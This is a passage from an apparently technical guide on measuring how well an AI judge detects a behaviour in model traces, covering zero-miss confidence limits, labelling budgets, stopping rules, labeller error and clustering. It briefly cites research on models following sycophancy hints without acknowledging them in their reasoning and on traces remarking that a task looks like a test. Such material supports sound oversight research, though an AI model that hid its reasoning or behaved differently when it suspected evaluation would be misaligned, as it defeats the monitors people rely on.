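| 90% | 50 | 35% |
| 95% | 24 | 61% |
| 99% | 5 | 91% |

A sample without misses is strong evidence against a recall of 60%, but it hardly distinguishes a recall of 95% from one of 99%. With only 50 labels, the labellers would find no missed case 55% of the time if the judge's recall were 80%, and 9% of the time if it were 50%.

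The 9% is the chance of drawing a sample with no missed case if recall is 80%, not the chance that recall is 80%. To get a probability for recall itself, the analyst needs a prior, and with zero misses the result depends heavily on which prior they choose.

### Why the prior matters so much at zero

The uniform prior adds one imaginary miss to the sample, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. This difference has little effect on the result if the labellers have found 20 misses, but a considerable effect if they have found none, because the imaginary miss is then the only one in the calculation. The table shows the effect of three priors on the same 200 labels. The last column gives the posterior probability that the other 9,300 cleared traces also contain no misses, which would mean that recall is exactly 100%.

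| Prior | Imaginary misses | Lower limit on recall | Probability of no misses at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 72% | 2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 79% | 15% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 91% | 68% |

A prior with even fewer imaginary misses would push the limit on recall towards 100%. We cannot tell from the labels which prior is right, because they are equally consistent with an omission rate of zero and one of, say, 0.01%. Changing from the Jeffreys prior to the uniform one lowers the limit by seven percentage points when the labellers find no misses, but by less than three, from 59.9% to 57.2%, when they find two.

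The uniform prior gives almost the same limit as Clopper–Pearson, which has guaranteed coverage. For 200 labels without a miss, the limit from the uniform prior is exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit for 201.

The Jeffreys limit has no such guarantee, and Brown and colleagues consider it too small at a count of zero. The dip in coverage described earlier for precision also affects the omission rate. If the true omission rate is just above the Jeffreys limit of 1.25% (a recall of about 79%), about 8% of samples, instead of the intended 2.5%, contain no misses and give an interval that excludes the true rate.

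Brown and colleagues' correction uses the Clopper–Pearson limit when the sample contains no missed cases. In the running example, it raises the upper limit on the omission rate from 1.25% to 1.83%, and the lower limit on recall falls from 79% to 72%. In their tables for small samples, the upper limit for no successes in 30 trials rises from 8.0% to 11.6%.

Their argument that Jeffreys limits approximate mid-P limits is also weaker at zero misses. The mid-P method counts half the probability of the observed result, so its two-sided upper limit in this case solves 1/2 × (1 − p)^n0 = 0.025. That is the same as (1 − p)^n0 = 0.05, the equation behind the rule of three. The mid-P upper limit on the omission rate is therefore 1.49%, compared with 1.25% from Jeffreys, although the two methods give nearly the same limits at most other counts.

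The uncorrected Jeffreys interval is still defensible. Samples without misses make it exclude the true omission rate too often only if that rate is between about 1.25% and 1.83%. Below that range, the interval from such a sample contains the true rate, and above it, such samples are rare enough to keep the error rate acceptable. The interval's average coverage is close to 95%. The Jeffreys prior is also more plausible than the uniform one for a rare behaviour. The uniform prior assigns a 50% probability to more than half of the cleared traces showing the behaviour, and only 1% to omission rates below 1%. The Jeffreys prior assigns 6% to those low rates, which is probably still too little for a good judge.

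These arguments support using the Jeffreys interval to describe which values of recall are likely, for readers who accept the prior. They are less convincing as support for a claim that a judge finds at least a certain share of cases, since a reader who doubts the judge has no reason to accept a prior that favours it. The corrected limit of 72% is a safer basis for that claim. Researchers should at least say which method they used, since two of them with identical labels could report minimum recalls of 72% and 79%.

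### Accept-on-zero testing

In a lawsuit, one side may have to search its documents and hand over the relevant ones. Both sides need to know whether the search was thorough enough, so lawyers use a pass-or-fail test called accept-on-zero testing. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents the search discarded and accept the search only if none is relevant.

Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, explains why the test is attractive. The usual way of estimating recall is to draw documents at random from the whole collection until the sample contains about 400 relevant ones. With a prevalence of ρ, this takes about 400/ρ documents. For accept-on-zero testing, the sample only has to be large enough that a search with inadequate recall would rarely pass:

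n ≈ 3.7 / (ρ × (1 − minimum recall))

If the minimum recall is 70%, the test requires about 12/ρ documents, where ρ is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 5.45%, that is about 220 documents, close to the 200 cleared traces in the running example. Estimating recall from 400 relevant documents would require more than 7,300 documents in total.

Dimm's main objection is that the test also rejects most searches that are good enough. A search with a recall of R passes with a probability of about

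0.025^((1 − R) / (1 − minimum recall))

When the minimum acceptable recall is 70%, a search with a recall of 80% passes about 9% of the time, and one with a recall of 90% passes about 29% of the time. A search needs a recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. If reviewers instead took a random sample of 400 relevant documents and required the search to have caught at least 300, a search with a recall of 80% would pass more than 97.5% of the time. The judge in the first version of the running example has a recall of 82.6% and would fail an accept-on-zero test with 200 labels about 87% of the time.

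Reviewers cannot simply draw another sample after a failure, because each attempt gives a poor search another chance to pass. A judge with a recall of 80% has a 9% chance of passing once, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Dimm also objects that a single borderline document can decide the outcome. Reviewers who see almost nothing but irrelevant documents may start to apply a stricter standard of relevance, and each relevant document they overlook makes the search more likely to pass.

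Dimm instead proposes testing in stages, using a sample from the whole collection. In the version meant to separate recalls above and below 75%, reviewers first find 25 relevant documents. They accept the search if it had caught at least 24 of them and reject it if it had caught 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue to 50, 100, 200 and then 400 relevant documents, with new thresholds at each stage. The thresholds allow for the repeated testing, so a search with recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Testing a search with 95% recall takes 34 relevant documents on average, and testing one with 80% recall takes 183. For a behaviour found in 5.45% of traces, reviewers would have to label roughly 600 and 3,400 traces to find that many.

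The objection applies to using the test to make decisions. If the labellers find no misses, that result is still just as informative, because it would be rare for a judge with low recall. But the objection does mean that a failed test is weak evidence of a bad judge. In the running example, one miss in 200 labels would fail the judge, even though its estimated recall would be 90%.

A count of zero misses is also no longer meaningful evidence about the judge if researchers use the same labels to improve it. Suppose the labellers find two misses, and the researchers rewrite the judge's prompt until it flags both. The 200 labelled traces now contain no misses only because the researchers fitted the prompt to them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the selection method to be final before anyone looks at the labels used to test it, so the researchers need a fresh sample to test the revised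 judge.

Choosing the best of several finished judges is less of a problem, but the limits have to account for the choice. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. If researchers tested ten prompts and reported one with no misses in 200 labels, the 2.5% in the Clopper–Pearson formula would become 0.25%. The upper limit on the omission rate would rise to 2.95%, and the lower limit on recall would fall from 72% to 62%.

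### A check with 200 agreements out of 200

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reason less well about invented people, places and dates than about real ones. It used a different kind of judge, which decided whether a model's answer meant the same thing as the reference answer when the two did not match exactly. To check the judge, a person labelled 200 randomly chosen answers as matches or non-matches, and the judge agreed with every label.

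Tighidet and colleagues describe the judge by its recall for matches and its specificity, which is its recall for non-matches. They put both at 100% but warn that the rates are still uncertain. For 200 successes in 200 trials, they give a lower 95% limit of 98.2% for each rate. This is the correct Clopper–Pearson limit, since 0.025^(1/200) = 0.982.

But neither rate can have had 200 trials unless the other had none. Only the matches test the recall for matches, and only the non-matches test the specificity, and together they make up the 200. The 98.2% is a valid lower limit for overall agreement. The limits for the two rates depend on how the labels divided, which Tighidet and colleagues do not report. Three possible divisions would give:

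| Matches | Non-matches | Lower limit on recall for matches | Lower limit on specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 150 | 50 | 97.6% | 92.9% |
| 180 | 20 | 98.0% | 83.2% |

These limits need no design weights or factor like N0/R1 because the sample was random. The only error is in the number of trials.

The error could matter for the models' scores. Tighidet and colleagues correct a raw score with the formula

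true accuracy = (raw accuracy + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With both rates at 100%, the formula leaves the raw accuracy unchanged. If specificity were really 83.2%, a raw accuracy of 90% would correspond to a true accuracy of 88%. The study's main finding is safer because it concerns the difference between real and invented material. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both, the formula divides that difference by (recall + specificity − 1), which makes it larger. At 83.2% specificity, for example, the 3.4-point drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would become 4.1 points.

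## How should a labelling budget be divided?

If the only goal is to estimate recall, nearly all the labels should go to the cleared stratum. In the running example with two misses, the best split is about 30 cleared traces for each flagged one, but this leaves too few labels on flagged traces to measure precision. A budget of 300 labels is also too small to show that recall is at least 90%. Showing that takes 480 to 730 labels on cleared traces, depending on the method, even if the labellers find no misses among them.

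### The split that minimises the variance of recall

By the delta method, the variance of the log-odds of recall is the sum of the squared relative errors of R1 and R0. With p1 for the precision and p0 for the omission rate, it is

variance = (1 − p1)/(p1 × n1) + (1 − p0)/(p0 × n0)

For a fixed total n1 + n0, this sum is smallest when moving one label between the strata would gain as much accuracy on one side as it loses on the other. That happens when

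n0/n1 = √[p1/(1 − p1) × (1 − p0)/p0]

With a precision of 90% and an omission rate of 1%, the ratio is √(9 × 99), or about 30. The sizes of the strata cancel out. The correction for drawing without replacement does not change the best split either, because it only subtracts a constant from the variance.

The table compares four ways to divide 300 labels, assuming that these rates are correct.

| Flagged labels | Cleared labels | Standard error of recall (points) | 95% Wilson interval for precision |
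|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290 | 8.4 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| 60 | 240 | 9.1 | 79.9% to 95.3% |
| 100 | 200 | 10.0 | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 150 | 150 | 11.6 | 84.2% to 93.8% |

Compared with the example's 100 flagged and 200 cleared labels, the best split for recall lowers the standard error of recall by only 1.6 points and makes the interval for precision more than three times as wide. A sensible plan is to decide how accurately precision needs to be known, label enough flagged traces for that, and use the rest of the budget on the cleared stratum. Extra labels improve the recall estimate much more than a better split does. With 100 flagged and 800 cleared labels, the standard error of recall is 4.9 points, but the labelling takes 45 hours instead of 15.

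The best ratio depends on the rates the labels are meant to measure. It falls to 5 if precision is 20%, and rises to 95 if precision is 90% and the omission rate is 0.1%. If a pilot sample contains no misses, the formula divides by zero, so the planner has to guess an omission rate.

If the goal is to estimate how many traces show the behaviour, rather than recall, the number of labels in each stratum should be proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)). In the example, that means labelling about six cleared traces for each flagged one.

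Webber studied this question for a collection of 5 million documents, of which a search had retrieved 500,000 and assessors could read 5,000. He found that intervals for recall were narrow when the search had high precision and low recall, and the division hardly mattered. The intervals were wide when precision was low and recall high, and it was then better to read more unretrieved documents.

The square-root formula gives the same pattern. For his collection, it gives equal samples of retrieved and unretrieved documents when precision is 90% and recall is 10%. When precision is 10% and recall is 90%, it gives about nine unretrieved documents for each retrieved one.

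Since nobody knows recall in advance, Webber suggests giving 20% of the labels to the retrieved documents and 80% to the others. In all the cases he tried, this split gave an interval reasonably close in width to the narrowest, though he warns that it makes precision harder to estimate. In the running example, the split is 60 and 240 labels, as shown in the second row of the table.

He also found that the usual rule, that four times as many labels halve an interval's width, holds for recall only once the interval is well under 50 points wide. Until then, extra labels narrow it more slowly.

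### How many labels a recall target needs

If the judge has correctly flagged G traces, recall is G/(G + misses). For recall to be at least t, the number of misses can be at most

G × (1 − t)/t

With 450 correct flags, recall is at least 90% if there are no more than 50 misses, and at least 95% if there are fewer than 24. To establish either level of recall, the sample has to be large enough to bring the upper limit on misses down to the corresponding number. The table shows how many cleared traces people would have to label, without finding a miss, to do this. It uses the zero-count limits from the previous section and holds R1 at 450.

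| Target recall | Misses allowed | Jeffreys | Rule of three (one-sided) | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 112.5 | 210 | 250 | 310 | 320 |
| 90% | 50 | 480 | 570 | 700 | 730 |
| 95% | 23.7 | 1,010 | 1,200 | 1,480 | 1,540 |

Labelling the number of traces in the Wilson column for a recall of 95% would take 77 hours at three minutes per trace. The Clopper–Pearson column is approximately 3.7 × N0/R1 × t/(1 − t), so the number of labels depends on the ratio of cleared traces to correct flags. A set ten times as large with the same proportions would need about the same number.

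These figures are minimums, because even a good judge will usually have some misses in a sample this large. If the true recall is 95%, a sample of 700 would contain no misses only about 16% of the time. To support a recall of 90% by the Clopper–Pearson method, the labellers need about 1,060 labels if they find one miss and 1,370 if they find two.

*SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027) uses the same allowance of G(1 − t)/t in a system that searches documents with a language model and reuses earlier answers to save model calls. If the model has already rejected a document for the condition "about sports", the system provisionally rejects it for "about baseball" as well. The model then checks a random sample of the rejected documents to estimate how many matching documents the shortcut wrongly rejected.

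With a 2.5% chance of error, their formula for the size of that sample gives the 700 labels in the table. They add a safety margin by planning for only 80% of the allowed misses, which raises the number to about 875. They also use a lower limit for G instead of an estimate. In the running example, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for R1 is 412, so the 90% target would need about 760 clean labels without the safety margin.

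The labellers can therefore read the flagged sample first, calculate a lower limit for R1, and then decide how many cleared traces to draw. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the second sample size is chosen this way, because the two samples are separate random draws.

Their experiments confirm that the number of checks need not grow with the collection. On one set of news articles, the system made about 29 checks per search whether there were 8,000 articles or 120,000. Checking a fixed 10% would have taken 128 checks for the smaller collection and 1,925 for the larger one.

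However, the guarantee doesn't apply to a judge's recall, because the system adds every miss it finds to its results, so G includes documents that only the check discovered. A measurement of the judge's own recall has to count those documents as misses. The system also treats the language model's answer as correct, so it guarantees agreement with the model rather than with people.

### When to subdivide the cleared stratum

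Labellers can look for misses more efficiently if they know where misses are likely to be. They might divide the cleared traces by the judge's score, a second judge's verdict, or keywords, and then sample the suspicious group more heavily. This helps only if the groups have different omission rates.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1,900 cleared traces contain the word "test" and include 76 of the 95 misses, while the other 7,600 include 19. A simple random sample of 200 cleared traces estimates the number of misses with a standard error of 66. Sampling in proportion to group size, with 40 traces from the first group and 160 from the second, only reduces it to 65. Labelling 100 traces from each group reduces it to 52. A simple random sample would need about 316 labels to achieve the same standard error.

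A second judge may separate the misses better than a keyword does. If it flagged 200 of the 9,500 cleared traces and 60 of those were misses, the labellers could read 50 of the 200 and 150 of the rest. The estimated number of misses would then have a standard error of 47. About 94% of the remaining variance would still come from the 9,300 traces that neither judge flagged.

It is easy to give the unsuspicious group too few labels. If the labellers read 180 traces with the word "test" and only 20 without it, each of the 20 stands for 380 traces. About 95% of the time they would find no miss among the 20, and the recall estimate would typically be 86%. The rest of the time they would usually find one, which would add 380 misses to the estimate and lower estimated recall to 50%. The standard error for the number of misses would be 89, larger than with no subdivision. Even if the labellers found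 no miss among the 20, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for that group would be 1,280 misses.

### Why many small strata inflate the number of misses

The other cost of subdividing is the half an imaginary miss that the Jeffreys prior adds to every stratum. One cleared stratum with 200 clean labels has an expected omission rate of 0.5/201, or 0.25%, which over 9,500 traces is about 24 misses. If the labellers split it into five equal strata and find no misses in 40 labels from each, the expected rate is 0.5/41, or 1.22%, and the expected number of misses is about 116. (Leaving out the labelled traces, which are known to be clean, changes these figures to 23 and 113.)

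The lower limit on recall falls from 79% to about 60%, although the labels are just as good.

Clopper–Pearson limits loosen even more. To keep the total error at 2.5% across five separate limits, the analyst can allow each only 0.5%. The upper limit on the omission rate is then 12.4% in every stratum, or at most 1,179 misses in total, and the lower limit on recall is 28% instead of 72%.

The remedy is to pool the strata and calculate one limit from all 200 labels, which the analyst can do if the labellers read the same share of every stratum and find no misses. This is safe because finding no misses in a sample spread evenly over the strata is at least as strong evidence as finding none in a simple random sample of the same size. Tran-Truong and colleagues also pool, drawing one random sample from all the rejected documents. In one of their tests, this used 21% fewer model calls than calculating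 a separate limit for each group, and in the worst case it used about 1% more.

### A design from police crash reports

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, sampled by model score to count crashes in Texas that involved a pregnant person. They started with 5,018,079 police narratives from 2017 to 2025. A keyword search picked out 6,840, and a model estimated the probability that each described a pregnant person involved in the crash. The model scored 5,333 above its threshold of 0.5.

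Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. People checked a sample of the 6,840 narratives and read a larger share of those with probabilities between 0.30 and 0.95, because the model was most likely to be wrong there. They also drew narratives at random from both ends of the scale and gave each label a design weight.

The rates come from 174 labelled narratives. After weighting, these represented 5,305 correct positives, 1,477 correct negatives, 5 misses and no false alarms, so the model's recall was 99.9% among the narratives that the keyword search found.

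The sample contained no false alarms, so a bootstrap would have put specificity at exactly 100%. Rafe and Das instead drew specificity from the Jeffreys posterior, using the number of narratives that people had labelled. The weighted count of 1,477 would have made specificity look far more certain than 174 labels justify.

To estimate how many cases the keyword search missed, the researchers had the model read 499,306 randomly chosen narratives that contained none of the keywords. It flagged 45. People could settle 42 of these and confirmed 14. Scaled up to the whole state, this gives an estimate of about 148 missed crashes, or a recall of 97.3% for the keyword search.

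This estimate assumes that the model missed no cases in the narratives it screened. Rafe and Das tested this mainly on the narratives closest to being flagged. Human reviewers read 1,446 narratives that the model had cleared and found no pregnancies, though they could not classify one narrative. Of these, 846 came from the 1,883 that scored above the model's minimum. For this group, Rafe and Das calculate an upper limit of about 133 further cases statewide.

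That limit provides little information about cases that the model cleared with full confidence. The other 600 labels came from narratives with the lowest possible score, and by the rule of three, 600 labels with no misses still allow an omission rate of 0.5%. Across 5 million narratives, that would be about 25,000 missed cases, far more than the study's total of 5,467. There is no reason to think the true number is close to that, but the labels alone cannot rule it out. Sampling by score works well for misses that the model scored above the minimum.

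### A reported saving of 85%

Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, report that stratification reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 85%. They checked language models that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. Their main measure was the mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference between the model's grade and a person's. They simulated labelling on three existing collections with three models, and stopped when the 95% interval extended no more than 0.05 either side of the estimate.

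The largest saving came from a single combination of model and collection, where six strata based on the model's grade and its probability for that grade reduced the average from 824 labels to 115. Strata based on the grade alone saved between 12% and 29% on another collection. More strata did not always help. In one case, the number of labels needed rose from 818 with five strata to 879 with seven.

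The 85% saving does not apply to recall, which depends on a few rare misses, whereas mean absolute error, like overall agreement, is an average over all the documents. For Cohen's kappa, stratification reduced the number of labels needed by at most about 20%, and on one collection it increased the number needed. For one model there, three strata needed 1,782 labels, whereas simple random sampling needed 1,298. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to the uneven strata, since the models had judged over 85% of the documents irrelevant. The strata in the running example are even more uneven, with 95% of the traces in the cleared stratum.

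### Why the stopping rule matters

A confidence interval is calculated on the assumption that the number of labels does not depend on the results. If people keep labelling until the result looks good, they have several chances to get a good result by luck, and they report only that one.

Suppose the judge's true recall is 70%, and labellers want to report a Clopper–Pearson lower limit above 70%. If they fix the sample size in advance, their chance of getting such a limit is at most 2.5%. If they check after every label, they can stop at about 180 labels with no misses, 270 with one, 350 with two, 430 with three, or 500 with four. They have about a 6% chance of stopping at one of these points, and the chance of stopping keeps growing if they continue past 500 labels.

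Stopping early is just as harmful. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search system and report only an estimate of recall have an incentive to use a small sample, because it is less likely to contain a miss.

Stopping when a Wald interval becomes narrow favours samples that happen to contain few errors, because the interval is narrowest for those samples, even though the rule does not explicitly favour high or low values. Merlo and colleagues recalculate a Wald interval after each label and stop when it is narrow enough. The example judge agrees with people on 98.6% of traces, so its first 30 labels would contain no errors about 65% of the time. The interval would then have zero width, and without a minimum sample size the rule would stop at once.

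Their results may point to a problem with either the stopping rule or the estimator. For one model, the true kappa was 0.211, but the average estimate over ten runs with three strata was 0.130, even though every run had stopped with a nominal margin of 0.05 or less.

The simplest safeguard is to fix the sample size, the strata and the method before reading any traces. If the labellers want the option to stop early, they can plan a few checks and divide the permitted chance of error among those checks, similarly to Dimm's multi-stage test. With five planned checks and a 0.5% chance of error at each, the labellers in the example would need about 260 clean labels, instead of 180, to claim a recall above 70% at the first check.

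Tran-Truong and colleagues use a plan of this kind. Before sampling, their system divides the rejected documents into groups, fixes the order in which it would read them, and assigns part of the permitted error to each possible stopping point. If the first sample does not support the target recall, the system reads the entire first group, removes it from the pool, and recalculates the limit for the rest. It continues group by group until the limit reaches the target or no unread documents remain. The limits for all possible stopping points hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, so the system can stop at any of them.

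Across 10.8 million simulated checks, including many in which recall was close to the target, the method's error rate stayed within the permitted level in all 540 combinations of settings. The highest error rate was about half the permitted level with one group of rejected documents and about a tenth with four groups. Dividing the permitted error over more stopping points therefore made the limits more cautious than necessary, which requires extra labels.

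## What errors do the intervals leave out?

The intervals described so far account only for sampling error, the chance that the labelled traces are not typical of the whole set. They assume that every hand label is correct and that every labelled trace is an independent draw from a fixed set. Adding labels narrows the intervals even if these assumptions are wrong. In the running example, modest violations of the assumptions can move recall, or its lower limit, by 10 to 25 percentage points.

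### False positives among the cleared traces

Suppose the judge has found every real case, but the labellers wrongly mark 1% of clean traces as showing the behaviour. In a sample of 200 from the 9,500 cleared traces, they will report two misses on average. Scaled up, that makes 95 misses, so estimated recall is 450/545, or 82.6%, although true recall is 100%. The first version of the running example has these same numbers, so both of its misses could be labelling mistakes.

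The 95% interval of about 60% to 96% excludes the true value, and more labels would not correct this. If the labellers read 2,000 cleared traces and wrongly marked 20, the Wilson interval would narrow to 75.5% to 88.0%, which still excludes the true value. The same error rate in the flagged stratum would have little effect, because only 50 of the flagged traces are clean.

Let f be the share of clean traces that labellers wrongly mark, and s the share of real cases that they recognise. Then

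true omission rate = (labelled omission rate − f) / (s − f)

With a labelled rate of 1% and s = 1, recall is 82.6% if f is zero, 90.4% if f is 0.5% and 97.9% if f is 0.9%. Measuring f to within a few tenths of a percentage point would take thousands of checked labels, but a second reader can check the two reported misses in a few minutes and catch most false positives.

An error rate of 1% is not unusually high. In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people describe the intentions behind 3,014 short video steps, and reviewed the descriptions several times. Auditors then checked 756 steps and found that 32 (4.2%) still needed correction. The auditors applied several criteria, so 4.2% is not a false-positive rate, but it shows how many errors can survive careful review. People also disagree about relevance in legal searches. *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2025)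 cites a finding by Oard and Webber that kappa in such work ranged from 0.31 to 0.59.

### Overlooked cases

Labellers can also fail to notice the behaviour, especially when it appears in only one sentence of a long trace. If they recognise only half of the judge's misses in their sample, the estimated number of misses falls from 95 to 47.5 and estimated recall rises to 90.5%.

Labellers who can see the judge's quotations will find the behaviour more easily in flagged traces, and the cases that the judge missed are probably also harder for people to spot. Both effects make recall look too high, because labellers overlook a larger share of the cases in unflagged traces. If they instead overlooked half the cases in both strata, the estimates of R1 and R0 would both halve, so recall would stay at 82.6% but precision would appear to be 45%.

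A sample with no misses is also weaker evidence of high recall if labellers overlook real cases. If they recognise 80% of real cases, researchers have to divide the upper limit on the omission rate by 0.8. This raises the Clopper–Pearson limit from 1.83% to 2.28% and reduces the lower limit on recall from 72% to 67%. If labellers recognise only half, the lower limit on recall falls to 56%. Researchers can estimate the share that labellers recognise by mixing traces with known cases into their pile and counting how many they find.

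### Blinding, double labelling and adjudication

A labeller who knows that the judge cleared a trace expects to find nothing in it and may read it less carefully. To prevent this, researchers can shuffle the flagged and cleared traces together and hide the judge's verdicts and quotations.

Researchers can also have two people label each trace separately and a third settle the disagreements. If the two labellers' errors were independent and each overlooked 20% of real cases, both would overlook only 4%. If each wrongly marked 1% of clean traces, both would wrongly mark only one in 10,000. In practice, labellers tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous sentences, so the gain is smaller. Reading the 200 cleared traces a second time takes 10 hours.

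Re-checking only some of the labels takes less work. Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010), in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, proposed having an authority verify a sample of the labels and estimating the error rates from it. Suppose an expert re-reads the two reported misses and 50 of the 198 cleared traces that the labellers marked clean. The expert confirms both misses and finds one that the labellers overlooked. Each of the 50 traces represents 198/50, or about four, of the traces marked clean, so the estimated number of misses in the sample rises from two to about six. Estimated recall falls to 61%. Re-checking only the reported misses could have removed misses but not added any.

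### Disputed definitions

Careful reading does not settle what counts as the behaviour. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied chain-of-thought faithfulness, defined there as whether a reasoning trace acknowledges a hint as a factor in the answer. Twelve models answered 498 questions with added hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 traces in which the model changed its answer to match the hint, and applied three classifiers to them:

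- A set of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces.
- The same patterns, with a panel of three language models for the traces they did not match, found one in 82.6%.
- A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found one in 69.7%.

The Wilson intervals for the panel method and Sonnet are each less than two percentage points wide, but the gap between their rates is 13 points. The gap is largest for sycophancy hints, such as a remark that a professor favours an answer. The panel method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of these traces and Sonnet in 53.9%. In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions the professor's suggestion, works through the problem and reaches the same answer. The text patterns counted any mention of the hint, while Sonnet looked for signs that the model had relied on it.

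For sycophancy hints, both methods found an acknowledgement in 1,095 traces. The panel method alone found one in another 883, and Sonnet alone in two. If Sonnet's verdicts are treated as the truth, those 883 traces are false alarms, and the panel method has a precision of 55.4% and a recall of 99.8%. If the panel method's verdicts are treated as the truth, the same traces are Sonnet's misses, and Sonnet has a recall of 55.4% and a precision of 99.8%. The choice also affects how models compare, since Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 for faithfulness by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet.

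Young attributes the disagreement to different definitions rather than mistakes. This is convincing for sycophancy hints, where nearly all the disagreements went one way, but less so for hints hidden in a question's metadata, where 151 went one way and 297 the other. Without hand labels, Young cannot tell how many of these were errors.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did collect hand labels. They inserted a wrong step into a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and sorted the continuations into three categories:

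- **Error propagation:** the final answer was wrong.
- **Self-correction:** the model noticed the wrong step and recovered.
- **Silent bypass:** the model reached the right answer without reacting to the wrong step.

Simple rules and a language-model judge assigned the original labels. When Jia and Mu ran four versions of the judge's prompt on the same 15,336 continuations, the share labeled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

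Two people then labelled 500 continuations independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 97.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.93. But of the 119 continuations that the judge had labelled as self-correction, they labelled 86, or 72%, as silent bypass. Only 13 continuations changed from silent bypass to self-correction. Jia and Mu think the likely cause was a clause in the judge's prompt that treated use of the correct value as an implicit correction, even if the model never mentioned the error. With a stricter prompt, the judge agreed with the human labels on 84.2% of continuations, up from 63.0%.

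Jia and Mu oversampled the continuations on which the four prompts disagreed, so the 72% does not apply to all the continuations. They also settled 12 disagreements between the labellers by choosing the label that matched the automatic one, which could raise the judge's measured agreement by up to 2.4 percentage points. Having a third person settle them without seeing the automatic label would have avoided this.

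The high kappa shows that two people can apply the written definition consistently, but someone who thinks using the right number without comment is self-correction could still agree with the judge. Other disagreements in the study were plain errors. In 18 cases, the answer-checking program marked a correct answer as wrong, usually because it read a stray letter "A" as the model's answer.

In the running example, labellers might disagree about a remark such as "this looks like a textbook question". They can mark these cases as borderline and calculate precision and recall under a broad definition that includes them and a narrow one that doesn't. Suppose 10 of the 90 correct flags and both misses are borderline. Under the broad definition, precision is 90% and recall is 82.6%. Under the narrow one, precision is 80% and the sample contains no misses, so estimated recall is 100%, with a lower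 limit of 70%.

### Several traces from one prompt

Reading ten traces from each of 20 prompts gives less information than reading one trace from each of 200 prompts, because traces from the same prompt tend to be alike.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labelled traces per prompt and ρ is the intra-prompt correlation, which is 0 if traces from the same prompt are no more alike than traces from different prompts and 1 if they always have the same label. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 200 labels give about as much information as 200/2.8 = 71 independent ones. If the labellers find no misses, the upper Wilson limit on the omission rate rises to 3.84/(71.4 + 3.84), or 5.1%, and the lower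 limit on recall falls from 72% to 48%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial formula is only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes the variance and not the chance of a zero count. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which here would let the omission rate vary from prompt to prompt. With the same correlation, it gives a less severe result:

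| Calculation for 200 labels without a miss | Upper limit on omission rate | Misses allowed | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, independent traces | 1.88% | 179 | 72% |
| Wilson, 71 effective labels | 5.10% | 485 | 48% |
| Clopper–Pearson, independent traces | 1.83% | 174 | 72% |
| Beta-binomial, 20 prompts of 10 traces | 3.39% | 322 | 58% |

Both adjustments depend on ρ. If the sample contains no misses, all the labels are the same, so labellers cannot estimate ρ from them. The judge's verdicts on all 10,000 traces give a rough idea of how strongly the behaviour clusters by prompt, although misses may cluster differently.

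Published correlations vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), the correlation within prompts was 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt, so 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.001 when comparing models on questions grouped by subject. Because the groups averaged 859 questions, even this small correlation gives a design effect of nearly 1.9. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no loss of effective sample size in a collection of human judgements where few shared a prompt.

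Whether clustering matters also depends on the claim. If the labellers draw single traces at random and the claim concerns only these 10,000 traces, the ordinary interval is correct however similar the traces are. If the claim extends to new prompts, the number of prompts limits what the labels can show. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* makes the same distinction for texts that share an author, where the analyst has to decide whether the collection is the whole population or a sample from it.

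The best remedy is to draw many prompts and label one trace from each, weighting the labels if some prompts have more cleared traces than others. If the labels already come in groups, a cluster bootstrap can resample whole prompts instead of single traces. It should keep each prompt's flagged and cleared labels together, because a prompt that produces many flagged cases may also produce many misses. Pan and colleagues resampled whole videos because their 3,014 steps came from only 32 videos.

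The cluster bootstrap also tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tested this by simulation with 20 authors and about 30 texts from each. Nominal 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained the true value 91.7% of the time, even with an imaginary author added to stabilise them. Resampling the texts within each author as well raised coverage to 94.7%. Neither bootstrap solves the problem of a sample without misses unless the analyst adds imaginary misses.

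For a formula such as Wilson's, the same work recommends a further correction that multiplies the effective sample size by (z/t)². Here t is the value corresponding to z in Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. With 20 prompts, t is 2.09, so the correction reduces the effective labels from 71 to 63 and the lower limit on recall from 48% to 45%.

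### Reusing the labels to improve the judge

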